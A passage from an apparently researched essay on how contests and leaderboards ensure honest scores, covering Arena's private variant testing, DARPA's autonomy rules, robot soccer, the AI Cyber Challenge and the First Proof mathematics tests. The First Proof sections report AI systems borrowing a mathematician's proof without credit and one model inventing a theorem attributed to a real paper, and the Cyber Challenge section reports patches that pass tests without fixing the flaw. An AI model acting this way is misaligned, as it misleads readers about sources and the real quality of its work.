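In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and did not separate luck from real differences between variants. A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the size of the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. The bias is larger with fewer votes. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about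 22 points too high.

Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the variants really differ and the developer releases the one that won. But a developer with 27 attempts still has an advantage over an equally capable developer with one attempt, and the variant that Arena's users prefer may not be the best for other purposes.

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues found that a developer testing three variants instead of one collected 19.4% of the site's prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. That objection seems fair, although training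 on what users ask would probably help on the live site too.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the site had disclosed the practice. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published a policy letting developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. In 2025 the operator promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. So private testing was public knowledge before the dispute, but readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell who had used it or how often.

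### Changes to Arena's policy

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 18 September 2025 the site introduced a "preliminary" label for the scores of models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until a model has enough fresh votes. Arena had planned to apply it only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes.

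New votes dilute the bias but don't remove it. An 11-point bias in the first 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes, and to 1 point after 30,000 more. Arena could remove it at once by counting only votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who made a model available early on the site, with a published score, to confirm in writing that they would release the same model. This should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Meta's entry. Under the version in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena will not pause tests of public models and always releases their scores.

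Developers may still test several unreleased variants, see their results privately and withdraw those they don't like. They don't have to publish the withdrawn scores or say how many variants they withdrew. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena may also have a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

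### Records of every attempt

A registered count of attempts would let readers judge how much luck could have contributed to a score. Arena runs the tests itself and already has this count, so it could publish it beside each score with little extra work. Counting is harder when a company runs a benchmark on its own computers. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set of candidates before seeing any results. They add that a declared number alone doesn't prove that the developer followed this procedure.

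The count of attempts also has to cover all of an entrant's accounts. Organisers could ask each account holder to name their employer and team, then add up the attempts for each company. Some people would lie, as Baidu's team might have done, but a false declaration is easier to punish than an ambiguous use of several accounts.

Publishing every tested variant with its score would be more informative than publishing a count, because readers could see how much the scores varied. In the 500-question example, if the 27 scores ranged from 66% to 74%, luck alone could explain the spread, and the top score would deserve little weight. If most of them were close to 74%, the top score would be much more believable. With question-by-question results, researchers could also measure the correlation between variants instead of assuming one.

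Developers may object that this would reveal unreleased products. Arena could largely address that concern by publishing the scores after the developer's next release, under the anonymous labels it already uses. If a developer refused even this, it could choose its best variant privately, and the organiser could retest that variant on new questions and publish only the new score. The organiser would have to allow only one retest and publish the result whatever it was, or the developer could choose among retests.

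## Ruling out human help while a robot or program runs

A score can also mislead if somebody helps the entry during the test, for example by steering a robot by radio or typing in a fix that a program was supposed to find. An entry that gets no such help is usually called autonomous. But every entry contains its makers' knowledge, so an organiser has to choose when they must stop adding to it. It helps to define autonomy by what information people may send to the entry, until when, and what stops them from sending more.

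### DARPA's rules for the desert races

An April 2003 version of the rules for the first driverless race required all computing and intelligence to be on board the vehicle. DARPA forbade teams to send their vehicle any signal on the route, whether by light, radio or sound. Vehicles could use GPS and other freely available navigation signals, but teams could not place beacons along the way. Teams also had to remove any remote controls before the start. A vehicle could send data out only with DARPA's approval, and DARPA would not approve any system that needed a signal in return.

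These limits applied once a vehicle had cleared the departure line. Before then, its team could repair it by hand and restart it as often as necessary for 20 minutes after the starting signal. After that, touching the vehicle, even with a tool or a remotely controlled device, meant disqualification.

Every vehicle carried a government-owned emergency-stop receiver, and DARPA reserved a radio channel to each one so that it could pause the vehicle or shut it down completely. In the 2005 race, according to DARPA (2006), a crew with a stop transmitter followed each vehicle in a pickup truck, and a command centre tracked them all. The trucks were there mainly for safety, but they also made it hard to help a vehicle by hand in the desert. They were much less use against a hidden radio receiver, which an inspector would have had to find before the start.

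Supervision on this scale is expensive. For the 2005 event, DARPA leased 30 trucks, used more than 200 staff in the last two weeks and spent about $7.8 million, not counting the prize.

DARPA's officials also made some driving decisions themselves. When a faster robot caught up with a slower one, they paused the slower one so that the faster one could drive round it. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), an account of Stanford University's winning robot, records that officials paused Stanley twice, for 9 minutes 20 seconds in total, to keep it away from Carnegie Mellon University's H1ghlander. At mile 101.5 they paused H1ghlander and let Stanley pass. This help was fair because it was open and available to every team, but the race therefore did not test whether a robot could overtake a moving vehicle.

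The truck TerraMax took two days to finish and spent the night in the desert with its systems running. DARPA described this as the first time a ground vehicle had operated autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from commands to stop and resume, and five gallons of diesel. Listing these exceptions makes the claim much easier to assess than just calling the truck "autonomous" would.

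### Two hours with the route file

In both desert races, teams received the route as a computer file two hours before the start. The 2005 file listed 2,935 map points, speed limits and the width of the corridor the robots had to stay in. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reported that many teams copied the file to their robots unchanged.

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, which entered H1ghlander and a second robot, Sandstorm, had 21 people waiting for the file in a mobile office, including 13 route editors and three people who set speeds. The team had also built a 1.8-terabyte database of satellite and aerial photographs, elevation models and laser scans. The laser scans came from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving in the Mojave Desert.

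The team's software turned the file into a smooth route, calculated a safe speed for each curve, and then divided the route into segments, which the managers assigned to the editors. The editors compared each segment with the photographs and scans, reshaped the tight turns as a racing driver would, and moved the path away from cliff edges. They marked gates, washouts and underpasses as slow, and paved roads and dry lake beds as fast. At least four people reviewed every segment. Finally, the team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, chose a finishing time for each robot, and the software adjusted the speeds to match.

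Stanford used a program for this step. It smoothed the route and set speeds for the bends in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the team gave Stanley no other information about the course. The team had built human judgement into Stanley's software earlier, in a more general form. To decide how fast the robot should cross rough ground, for example, they recorded a person driving over such ground. They then chose settings for the largest jolt allowed and how quickly the robot would speed up again afterwards, so as to best reproduce the driver's speeds. Unlike a Red Team editor's mark for a particular washout, those settings applied to any rough road.

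### Whether editing the route was assistance

The rules allowed the Red Team's editing because they restricted communication only once a vehicle was on the course. The editing fits less well with DARPA's stated purpose for the first race, which was to promote vehicles that could cross varied terrain without road signs or "pre-programmed routes". An editor who marks a washout as a place to drive slowly has done some of the terrain reading that the robot was meant to do.

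But all the robots started with a good deal of help. DARPA's file gave the approximate route and the speed limits, so, as Thrun and colleagues point out, no robot had to plan its way across the desert. The robots still had to find the road and avoid obstacles themselves, including ones an editor could not see in old photographs, such as a rock that had fallen the day before.

Teams disagreed about how much the editing helped. Team Overbot (2005), a rival entrant, concluded from the 2004 race that manual planning was "not greatly helpful", because Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had crashed three times in eight miles despite it. This is weak evidence, since a robot can crash even on a well-planned route. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, a report on Carnegie Mellon's method, that human drivers slow down for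 harsh terrain but robots did not yet do this without planning beforehand. Stanley slowed down without such planning to some extent, but only after hitting the first rut.

The 2005 results don't settle whether route editing helped. Stanley won by about 11 minutes without any route editors, so editing was clearly not necessary to win. However, Whittaker had set H1ghlander a target time of 6.3 hours, which would have beaten Stanley by about 35 minutes. H1ghlander's average speed implies that it took about 7.3 hours. Sandstorm took about 7.1 hours against a target of 7.0, so its average speed was very close to the one people had chosen for it that morning. The best test would have been to run the same robots again with the unedited file.

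It seems right to call the editing permitted assistance. It doesn't make Sandstorm's second place undeserved, but Sandstorm crossed the desert with the help of a large survey and two hours of work by 21 people, and a military user who lacked either could not count on the same performance.

DARPA gradually reduced teams' opportunity to study the route and plan for it by hand. The early rules for 2004 banned teams from surveying the route during only the last two hours before the race. In 2005, DARPA closed the surrounding area to them from 29 July, ten weeks before the race. For the 2007 Urban Challenge, it gave the finalists a map of the course two days ahead, but held back the mission file, which listed the checkpoints in the order the vehicle had to visit them, until five minutes before each launch. Teams could still spend two days adding notes to the map, but they could not plan the journey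 itself by hand. Releasing information later takes an organiser almost no extra effort, although it leaves teams less time to find an error in the file.

### Operators on a poor connection

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which held its final in California in June 2015, allowed human operators throughout. Its robots had to do eight tasks based on a disaster site, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators sat out of sight of the course and worked through a network that DARPA controlled.

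DARPA deliberately made this network worse while the robots worked indoors. A link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open in both directions. A much faster link carried pictures and other sensor data from the robot, but only in one-second bursts with blackouts of up to 30 seconds between them. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels (about 920,000 bytes) would take almost 13 minutes to send over the slow link, so an operator who wanted a clear view usually had to wait for the next burst.

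A robot that needed constant steering would therefore have been nearly useless indoors. It had to keep its balance and finish a movement on its own between bursts of communication, while people could still decide what it should do next. This is a realistic division of labour for a damaged building with poor radio reception. Team KAIST, from South Korea, won the $2 million prize by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes 28 seconds, and two other teams also completed all eight.

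The score measured people and robot together, so two teams could get the same result even if one robot chose its own grip on the valve and the other waited for an operator to choose it. The limit on data didn't distinguish these cases either, because commands are so much smaller than pictures. At 9,600 bits per second, the slow link could carry about 3 million bytes during KAIST's run, enough for many thousands of short instructions. To find out how much the robots decided for themselves, a judge would also have needed a record of the commands.

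### Isolated machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, programs competed to find and repair security flaws in other software. Each system had to analyse programs it had never seen, prove flaws existed by triggering them, and produce corrected versions that still worked. DARPA (2014) forbade human help with any of this reasoning in both the qualifying round and the final. The penalty was disqualification, with possible further action under federal law.

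The ban on human help was hard to enforce in the qualifying round because teams competed over the internet from their own premises. They received more than 100 flawed programs, and a team could have had an expert repair a few by hand. As DARPA's main published check, officials visited a team before inviting it to the final and watched its system analyse a fresh set of programs. This would probably have exposed a team that had relied heavily on people, but it might have missed one whose experts had added a few repairs to a good automatic result, unless DARPA compared the system's success rates on the two sets.

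DARPA planned other safeguards but refused to disclose what they were or when it would carry out inspections. It gave an email address for reporting human interference. Secrecy makes cheating riskier because entrants can't plan around a check they don't know about, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the checks were any good.

For the final, DARPA could enforce the ban physically. The 2014 plan let finalists either bring their own computers or use ones that DARPA provided. By the time of the event, in Las Vegas in August 2016, all seven systems were running on identical machines supplied by DARPA and cut off from the internet. A robotic arm carried discs of data out of the isolated area so that the audience could follow the contest, but nobody could use the arm to send advice in.

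Under the scoring plan that DARPA published in 2014, a system's score for each program in each round was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1, depending on how well the program still worked. Security was 2 if no rival had proved a flaw in the program during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals whose copies the system had broken into. The three were multiplied, so a system that kept a program fully working, blocked every attack and broke into three of its six rivals' copies scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. A system that broke the program while trying to repair it scored 0, and its team could not correct the mistake once the final had started.

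Mayhem, a system built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, although it stopped working properly partway through the final and its makers could only watch. It then competed against teams of human experts at the DEF CON conference and came last. The isolated final had shown that a machine could do this work alone, and the second contest gave a much better idea of how well it could do it. DARPA also promised in its rules to release the final's network traffic and repaired programs to the public, so that outsiders could study what each system had done.

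### Radio traffic in robot soccer

In RoboCup's Standard Platform League, the robots on a team need to communicate with one another, so the organiser can't rule out human help by turning off wireless communication. The draft rules for 2025 prohibit human control and any processing on outside computers. RoboCup allows only the robots' built-in wireless cards and the access points it provides, and it can disqualify a whole team if one member uses anything else.

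It also limits how much data the robots may send each other. A team can send 1,200 messages per game, each carrying at most 128 bytes, for a total of roughly 154,000 bytes, less than a typical photograph. Over two ten-minute halves, that is about one message a second for the whole team, or one every seven seconds for each of seven robots. A program called GameController, which passes the referee's decisions to the robots, counts the messages and reports how many each team has left. Officials also have a computer with two monitors beside the field, partly for checking that teams follow the network rules. If a team exceeds the limit or breaks the rules on communication between robots, its goals for that game are reduced to zero, even if the violation is discovered after the game.

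The cap is a good way to make teams send only useful information, which is the league's stated reason for planning to lower it. It does little by itself to prevent human control, because "move left" fits easily into 128 bytes and a person could win a match with a few dozen such commands. The organiser's control of the network matters more for autonomy, because it lets the organiser see which devices are using the network.

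The rules allow people some contact with the robots. Each robot may send its team's computer a small packet of diagnostic data every two seconds, which lets the team follow what its robots are doing, but the team may not reply. At half-time, the team has ten minutes to swap robots or change their programs, so a coach who notices a weakness in the opposing defence can exploit it in the second half.

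The league also discourages robots from depending on the official radio signal. When the referee blows the whistle for a kick-off, GameController waits 15 seconds before telling the robots that play has begun. A robot that recognises the whistle can start at once, while the others must wait for the message. The robots' microphones must therefore be on, which leaves a gap in the radio checks. A spectator who used a sound as a command would break the ban on human control, but the command would not appear on either monitor.

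### Remote control in Beijing's humanoid races

Beijing's races for humanoid robots have allowed remote control more openly. In the first half-marathon, in April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished. According to press reports, operators ran beside their robots with handheld controllers. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, followed a human runner with a transmitter on his back and finished in 2 hours 40 minutes.

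Tiangong's method would have broken DARPA's 2004 rules in two ways, because it used a signal from a team member and a beacon for navigation. The robot controlled its own balance and stride for 21 kilometres, which was the hard part for most of the competitors. But the person in front chose the path, so the result is good evidence of walking ability and endurance and little evidence of navigation ability.

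The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing that August, also included both remote-controlled and autonomous robots. A Unitree H1 won the 1,500 metres under remote control, while Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres running autonomously. This difference could not be seen from the finishing times alone.

By the second half-marathon, in April 2026, the organisers were adjusting times to favour autonomous robots. Press reports said a remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The title went to another Honor robot, which navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. About four in ten of the robots reportedly navigated autonomously.

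If the adjustment multiplies a remotely controlled robot's time, any multiplier above about 1.044 would have reversed the order of these two. A multiplier of 1.2, for example, would turn 48:19 into 57:59. Choosing the multiplier means judging how much navigation is worth, and the choice could easily decide a close race. Publishing the original time and the type of control beside the adjusted result would let readers make that judgement themselves.

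An adjustment like this also requires someone to find out which robots are remotely controlled. That is easy if an operator is jogging alongside with a controller, but an operator could also send directions unseen from a following car or a laptop beyond the finish line. A team's declaration is weak evidence for the same reason as a signed statement in any other contest, especially if declaring remote control would lose it the title.

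### Choosing between a ban, a restricted link and a penalty

If the organiser can enforce a ban on human help, a judge can draw the most useful conclusion, which is that nobody helped the entry while it ran. Mayhem's makers had no way to contribute during the final, so nobody has to work out how much of its performance then came from them. But if enforcement fails, a team could use a hidden receiver to drive a supposedly autonomous robot remotely, and the score would look the same. Bans therefore suit software that can run on the organiser's own machines better than robots that teams bring with their own radios.

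If the organiser restricts the link to the robot and runs the only connection, it knows the most data that people could have sent and can record what they did send. A judge can then conclude that the robot managed with at most that much help, without having to assume that people did nothing. This fails if the team has a second connection, and it can mislead if a small amount of data contains all the important decisions. An organiser can learn more by cutting the link without warning for a minute or two. If the robot continues sensibly and has no other connection, it must be doing at least that part of the work itself.

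A scoring penalty for remote control lets more teams enter, including those whose robots can run but not yet navigate, and gives them a reason to add autonomy later. It supports the weakest conclusion, because the same adjusted time can come from a fast robot with a driver or a slower one without. It also gives teams a reason to lie. With a multiplier of 1.2, a team whose remotely controlled robot finishes in 50 minutes gets a time of 60 minutes if it admits the remote control and 50 if it passes the robot off as autonomous. A larger multiplier gives honest teams more reason to develop autonomy, but it also increases the advantage of a false declaration, so it requires stricter radio checks.

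## Tests run by the organiser with logged resources

An organiser that runs every entry itself can prevent human intervention, limit the resources each entry uses and record what happened. DARPA tested software this way in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, and a group of mathematicians did the same for research problems in the second and third rounds of First Proof in 2026. Both published enough material for outsiders to check and sometimes reinterpret the results.

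### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In the AI Cyber Challenge, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge nine years earlier, systems competed to find and repair security flaws without human help. They worked on real open-source programs written in C and Java, and could now use commercial language models. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems analysed 53 challenge projects over about 143 hours. Each project was based on a real program, and the organisers had planted flaws in most of them. *SoK*, a later study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

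A system could prove that a flaw existed by submitting an input that crashed the program, for up to 2 points. A patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program earned up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied a system's score on each project by

1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system that was right nine times in ten lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right once in ten lost 66%. Entrants could therefore try as often as they liked, but careless attempts became expensive.

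DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organisers kept people out of the running systems. Each team installed its system in a cloud account that DARPA paid for, and lost access to the account when the round opened. The running system had to report the same version number as the code in a repository DARPA provided. It could connect only to the competition's server, approved commercial language models and whatever it needed to build the programs. Teams had practised under these conditions in three unscored rounds, so that they and the organisers could fix faults before money was at stake.

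Each system also had to log its use of language models in a standard format, including the inputs, outputs and time taken. DARPA used these logs to calculate spending, and ignored any submission that arrived after a team had used up either budget. A team could have programmed its system to leave calls out of the log, but DARPA had issued the access keys for the commercial models, so it could presumably have checked the logs against the providers' bills.

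### Custom models and the release of code

Teams could train their own models, but DARPA had to approve each one at least seven days before the round and be able to reproduce it. A team had to provide the licences, a hardware description, training instructions, and a script that prepared the data without further changes. It also had to publish the model's weights and architecture, but could keep the training data private as long as DARPA's staff had access to it. DrivenData makes similar demands of its winners, but only after a contest, so it has to take back a result if a check fails.

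The guide forbids "pre-baking", which means building a model that works like a lookup table from known programs to their flaws and then submitting the answers by brute force. Teams also could not look for the planted flaws by comparing a challenge with the program's public version or by recognising the organisers' coding style. The guide does not forbid training on past vulnerabilities, and a ban would have been odd because human security experts also learn from old flaws.

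It would be hard to tell exactly when a model is memorising old flaws rather than learning from them. DARPA made this distinction less important by keeping the choice of programs secret until the round began. The organisers also wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, inspired by historical ones, so a model that had memorised every published flaw would still have had to find new ones.

Only one team used a model it had fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues explain that training a model was expensive and uncertain, whereas prompting a leading commercial model was more predictable. The disclosure rules may also have encouraged teams to use commercial models. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) exempt commercial products, and anything a team had owned before the contest, from the open-source requirement. A team that trained a small model had to show DARPA all its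 data, but did not have to show how a company had trained any much larger model the team relied on.

All seven finalists had to release their semi-final and final systems under an open-source licence within two weeks of the final. If a team did not, DARPA could publish the code itself. Four teams had released theirs by 8 August 2025, the day of the results, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

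### What the code and logs added to the ranking

Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' database and the teams' code, found that most of this lead had a simpler cause than a much better system for finding and fixing flaws.

| Team | Final score | Points lost for inaccuracy | What the records add |
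|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | Scored in all seven phases of the final |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | No activity after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | No activity after the fourth phase |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | A bug in submitting patches kept its patch score low |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | Crashed after producing over 1,200 inputs for one flaw |

Atlanta was ahead by late in the second phase, but it gained most of its final lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. It deserved to win, because a system that breaks down is little use to the people who maintain software. But someone choosing a method to build on would want to know how the systems compared while they were all running. The Java flaws are a better comparison for this, since the organisers released nearly all of them in the first two phases. Theori earned 31.6 points for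 proving Java flaws and Atlanta earned 27.0, although a fault kept Atlanta's system from attempting any of the challenges based on one Java program. Theori would have come second overall without its penalty for inaccuracy, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

Several of the study's authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, and this is a reason for caution about their judgements of rival designs. It is less of a concern for their main finding, because that comes from the organisers' records and makes Team Atlanta's victory look less like a technical triumph.

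The researchers also tried basic tools on the same 63 planted flaws. A fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to another program until it crashes, found 34. The researchers gave two simple patching agents the crashing inputs, and the agents fixed 36 flaws between them. These conditions were easier than those the finalists had faced, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The finalists proved 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, largely thanks to language models.

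Two human reviewers examined the simple agents' patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. A typical bad patch stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. The finalists' systems also produced such patches, mostly at lower rates, so a contest that relied only on automatic tests would have rewarded some repairs that a maintainer would refuse.

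The spending records show that the budgets restricted few teams. Atlanta used 87% of its computing allowance and 59% of its model credits, while five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credits. Larger budgets would probably not have changed the rankings much.

The logs were much less helpful for explaining individual successes and failures. DARPA had designed them mainly to monitor and score the systems during the round. Teams uploaded only some of their logs to avoid slowing their systems down, and did not have to keep events in order. Zhang and colleagues usually could not tell why a system had missed a particular flaw. They recommend that future organisers plan for later analysis from the start by requiring intermediate results and a record of each system's decisions.

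### First Proof in February and June 2026

First Proof's organisers ask mathematicians for problems they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026 the organisers put ten such problems online, let anyone try them for a week and then released the solutions. Participants ran their own systems. The organisers did not grade the answers or verify how much human help the systems had received.

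First Proof's rules did not allow mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them, which made the results hard to interpret. The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes one entrant, apparently OpenAI, saying it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. Other answers seemed to come from week-long conversations with a model.

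For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June, using a procedure described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

1. Each entry had to be code that called publicly available models. First Proof copied it to a newly rented Amazon machine.
2. The system received all ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction and only one shot at each problem.
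3. It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). There was no limit on their number.
4. First Proof collected the answers and logs, shut the machine down and later published everything, including the code.

The organisers rated the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". The remaining doubt is probably about the internet connection, which the machines needed to call the models and fetch papers. A team could in theory have used the connection to consult a mathematician, but it would have had to hide this in code and logs that it knew the organisers would publish.

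To keep the problems secret, the organisers also let contributors show them to an AI system only if the provider kept no data. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models under that condition and dropped two problems that turned out to be too close to published results. They could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it on those terms. The screening may have slightly disadvantaged Princeton University's entry, since its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the models that had already failed on all ten remaining problems.

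Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts read each answer and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An answer with a mathematical error could still pass with minor revisions if the expert judged that a specialist could be trusted to fix the error without another review.

| System | Main base model | Problems passed | Cost of model use |
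|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on one more problem, while UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much and passed on the same number. Without the costs, a reader could not tell how much more computation these two systems used. With only one run on ten problems, a difference of one could easily be luck.

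ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's service returned repeated errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the problem on a separate retry. ProofCouncil would have led 6 to 4 without that retry, and might have led 7 to 5 if it had been given one too, since Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved the problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got "six or seven" basically right, which is a fair summary. Princeton's team reported that timeouts had also corrupted parts of its run, so its single pass probably understates what the system could do.

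The organisers spent less than $35 in total on rented machines, and the systems used about $9,100 worth of model calls. Expert time is harder to find than computing, because each problem needed several people who understood a narrow field well enough to spot a subtle error.

### Uncredited borrowing

The referees were especially useful on Problem 2. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently solved a famous question about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band. For First Proof he wrote a variant that required the systems to find a new proof or translate his argument to a different kind of map, because quoting his theorem would not answer it.

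Three systems translated Schwartz's argument and passed. Some followed his paper almost line by line, even using the same letters as labels. ProofCouncil did not cite the paper. UCLA's system cited two much older authors but not Schwartz, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background to another part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who had submitted such work "would have been flagged for plagiarism".

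All three answers still passed because the organisers had told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however poor its citations. This rule was reasonable for a test of whether AI can produce correct proofs, but it makes a pass weak evidence of original thought. The World Computer Chess Championship might have disqualified a program for comparable borrowing. First Proof published the referees' reports, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

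On Problem 1, referees suspected that two systems had drawn on work by the mathematician Turetsky without naming him, but they could not be sure. A log may show that a system downloaded a paper during the test, but checking whether the underlying model had already learned the argument in training requires different tests.

Expert readers also found that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had invented a theorem in its answer to Problem 4. The system attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, which contained no such result, and easily deduced the required statement from it. The invented theorem was essentially what the system had been asked to prove.

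### The third round, in October 2026

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty referees met on 8 and 9 October. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so poor citations showed up in the scores even when the proof was correct. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above.

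First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems at a cost of $1,888, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a cost of $36. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

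The organisers introduced negative scores to discourage answers that were probably wrong. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should answer only when it has a better than even chance of being right. Siege left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. A mathematician might prefer Siege to a system that solves more problems but never leaves one blank, because finding the error in a plausible proof can take days.

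The count of solved problems also doesn't reflect that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search, while the other two apparently did not. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining this round with June's into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before, which implies seven in June, but the editorial decisions in the June report add up to six. The organisers may have credited ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to the service failure.

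### Models that the organiser cannot inspect

First Proof publishes the code of each harness, but most of the mathematics happens inside a model that a company runs on its own computers. The organisers can record what they send and receive, but they can't check which weights produced the answer, what data the company trained the model on, or whether the service made several attempts and returned the best one. The term "one shot" therefore describes only what the organisers did.

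Humanize was the exception in October. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Humanize's base model as Kimi K3, which has public weights and which the team ran itself. Anyone with enough computing power could keep a copy and repeat the test years later, even if the developer stopped offering the model. But Humanize solved none of the problems, at a cost of about $2,000. If the organiser had required weights it could inspect, it would have excluded every system that solved a problem.

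First Proof's rules also exclude models that companies have not released. This fits the organisers' aim of telling mathematicians about tools they can use, but the test therefore can't measure the companies' strongest internal models. For those, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. On 6 October, the day after First Proof finished its runs, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. The paper also reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives some idea of its success rate. OpenAI provided the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the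 results, whereas First Proof published the full logs for all its entries, including those that failed.

Contamination is hard to rule out even in a controlled test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. They argue that a fixed set of problems, a fixed budget and a published harness deal with selective reporting, hidden costs and human guidance. They do not claim the same for contamination, because a model may have read part of a solution in the literature. First Proof's unpublished problems reduce this risk, but a new question can still have an answer very close to an old one, as happened with Schwartz's problem.

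### The version of the scoring code

An organiser's records should cover the grader as well as the entries. DARPA first announced that the Cyber Challenge final had contained 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The teams' systems had found 54 of them, so the correction raised their share from 77% to 86%. The corrected announcement also describes the patching rate of 68% as a share of the flaws found, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The systems also found genuine flaws that had not been planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, whereas Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

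Errors of this kind are easy to correct if the organiser publishes the underlying numbers, but a fault in scoring software can be much harder to notice. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) audited VLA-Arena, a leaderboard for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It tests the models in simulation and reports their success rate and a safety cost that rises when, for example, the robot knocks something over. A lower cost is meant to indicate a safer robot.

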